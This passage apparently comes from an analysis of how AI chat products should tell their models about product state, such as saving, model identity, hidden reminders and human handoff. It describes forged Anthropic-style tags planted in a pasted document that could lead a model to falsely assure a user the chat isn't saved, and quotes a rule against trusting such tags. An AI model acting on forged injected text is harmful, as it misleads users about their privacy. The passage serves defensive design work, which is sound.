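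Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution, which puts more emphasis on character and virtue. The contrast matters less here because neither a rule against lying nor an honest character can reveal whether a switch is on. At most, either can lead the model to admit that it doesn't know.

Models also don't fully comply with the rules their developers train them on. In OpenAI's tests of compliance with the Spec, its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s overall. The score covers the whole document, so it doesn't measure how often a model misdescribes its product, but it is too low for a company to treat a trained rule as a guarantee. Trained rules can also become outdated, just as trained facts do. OpenAI expected newer models to do somewhat better because it had changed the Spec since it trained the older ones.

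### Text that only the model sees

Advertisements appear on the user's screen but not in the model's context. Anthropic's reminders have the opposite problem, since they reach the model but don't appear on the user's screen. The Opus 5 prompt lists six of them, including a cyber warning, an ethics reminder and a long-conversation reminder. Anthropic's software adds the last of these to the end of the user's message so that Claude can "keep its instructions over long conversations".

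Anthropic evidently expects instructions at the start of a long context to lose some of their effect, and the repeated prompt in Claude Code's plan mode seems to be a similar remedy. If instructions lose their effect, facts in the system prompt may too. A company that relies on the prompt to tell the model about saving should test the model's answer after 200 messages as well as after two.

A reminder can confuse the user. If it changes the model's tone, the user notices the change but can't see why it happened. If the model responds to the reminder directly, the user gets an answer to something they never wrote. The model may then insist that the words were in the user's message, since that is where they appear in its context, and neither has enough information to resolve the disagreement.

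Placing reminders in the user's message also makes them easy to forge. Anthropic warns Claude that users can add tags that claim to come from Anthropic, and tells it that genuine reminders never reduce its restrictions. Checking whether a tag reduces restrictions is a reasonable test for safety instructions, but it doesn't work for product state. A forged tag that reads "The product is not saving this chat" would pass because it reduces no restriction. Users have little reason to forge such a tag themselves, but it could be in a document that someone else wrote. If the user pasted in that document and then asked about privacy, the model might wrongly say that the chat isn't being saved.

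Messages about the product's state should go in a part of the context that users and documents can't write to, such as OpenAI's system, developer or tool messages. Under the 2025 Spec, tool messages have no authority to give instructions, but they can still carry facts such as "saving is off".

Companies could also show users that a reminder exists, perhaps as a small mark on the message that opens when clicked. They have little reason to hide the long-conversation reminder, which apparently depends on the chat's length. The cyber warning is a harder case, for the same reason as flags on conversations about planned violence. But the model can truthfully tell any user who asks that Anthropic sometimes adds text to messages, since Anthropic has published that fact.

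### Choosing a route for each kind of state

The best route for a fact depends mainly on how many users share it and how quickly it changes. A rule that is the same for everyone can go in the system prompt, but a setting that one user can change mid-conversation needs an inserted message or a tool. The route also depends on how much harm a wrong answer could do. Getting a product name wrong is merely embarrassing, but someone could die waiting for human help that was promised by mistake, so the model should never be the only source for such a promise.

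When a company tells its model what human help is available, it has to separate its own services from those of others. Anthropic tells Claude not to make categorical claims about confidentiality or the involvement of authorities when it directs people to crisis helplines, because policies on these vary. That caution is right for organisations that Anthropic doesn't run. But a company knows whether it has its own reviewers and what they do, so it has no good reason to be vague about them.

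The software that draws the page should give the model a record of the notices and ads it displays, leaving out the content of the ads. Wongbandue's case shows why the model should not assume that the user has read and understood a displayed notice.

| Kind of state | Recommended route | Reason | Best argument against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model identity | The software attaches the exact name to every reply, in the context and on the screen | A router can change the model from one message to the next | A changed name can reveal that the software has judged the user to be in distress |
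| General features | System prompt for the main ones, and a documentation tool for the rest | They are the same for most users but change too often for training | Somebody has to keep both up to date, and the model may not consult the tool |
| Saving and privacy | A message from the storage system at the start and after every change | The answer affects what the user is willing to write | If the message is wrong, the model turns a technical fault into a confident assurance |
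| Notices shown | A record from the software that draws the page, without the content of ads | The user may ask about a notice that the model did not write | The model may assume that the user understood a notice they never read |
| Filter actions | A short note in the history in place of the blocked text | The model can explain the gap and won't treat a partial reply as complete | People who want to defeat the filter can learn from the explanation |
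| Human handoff | System prompt for what the company offers; the interface announces a handoff only after the staff system confirms it | A false promise can stop someone from seeking other help | A blunt statement that nobody is coming could make a person in crisis feel abandoned |
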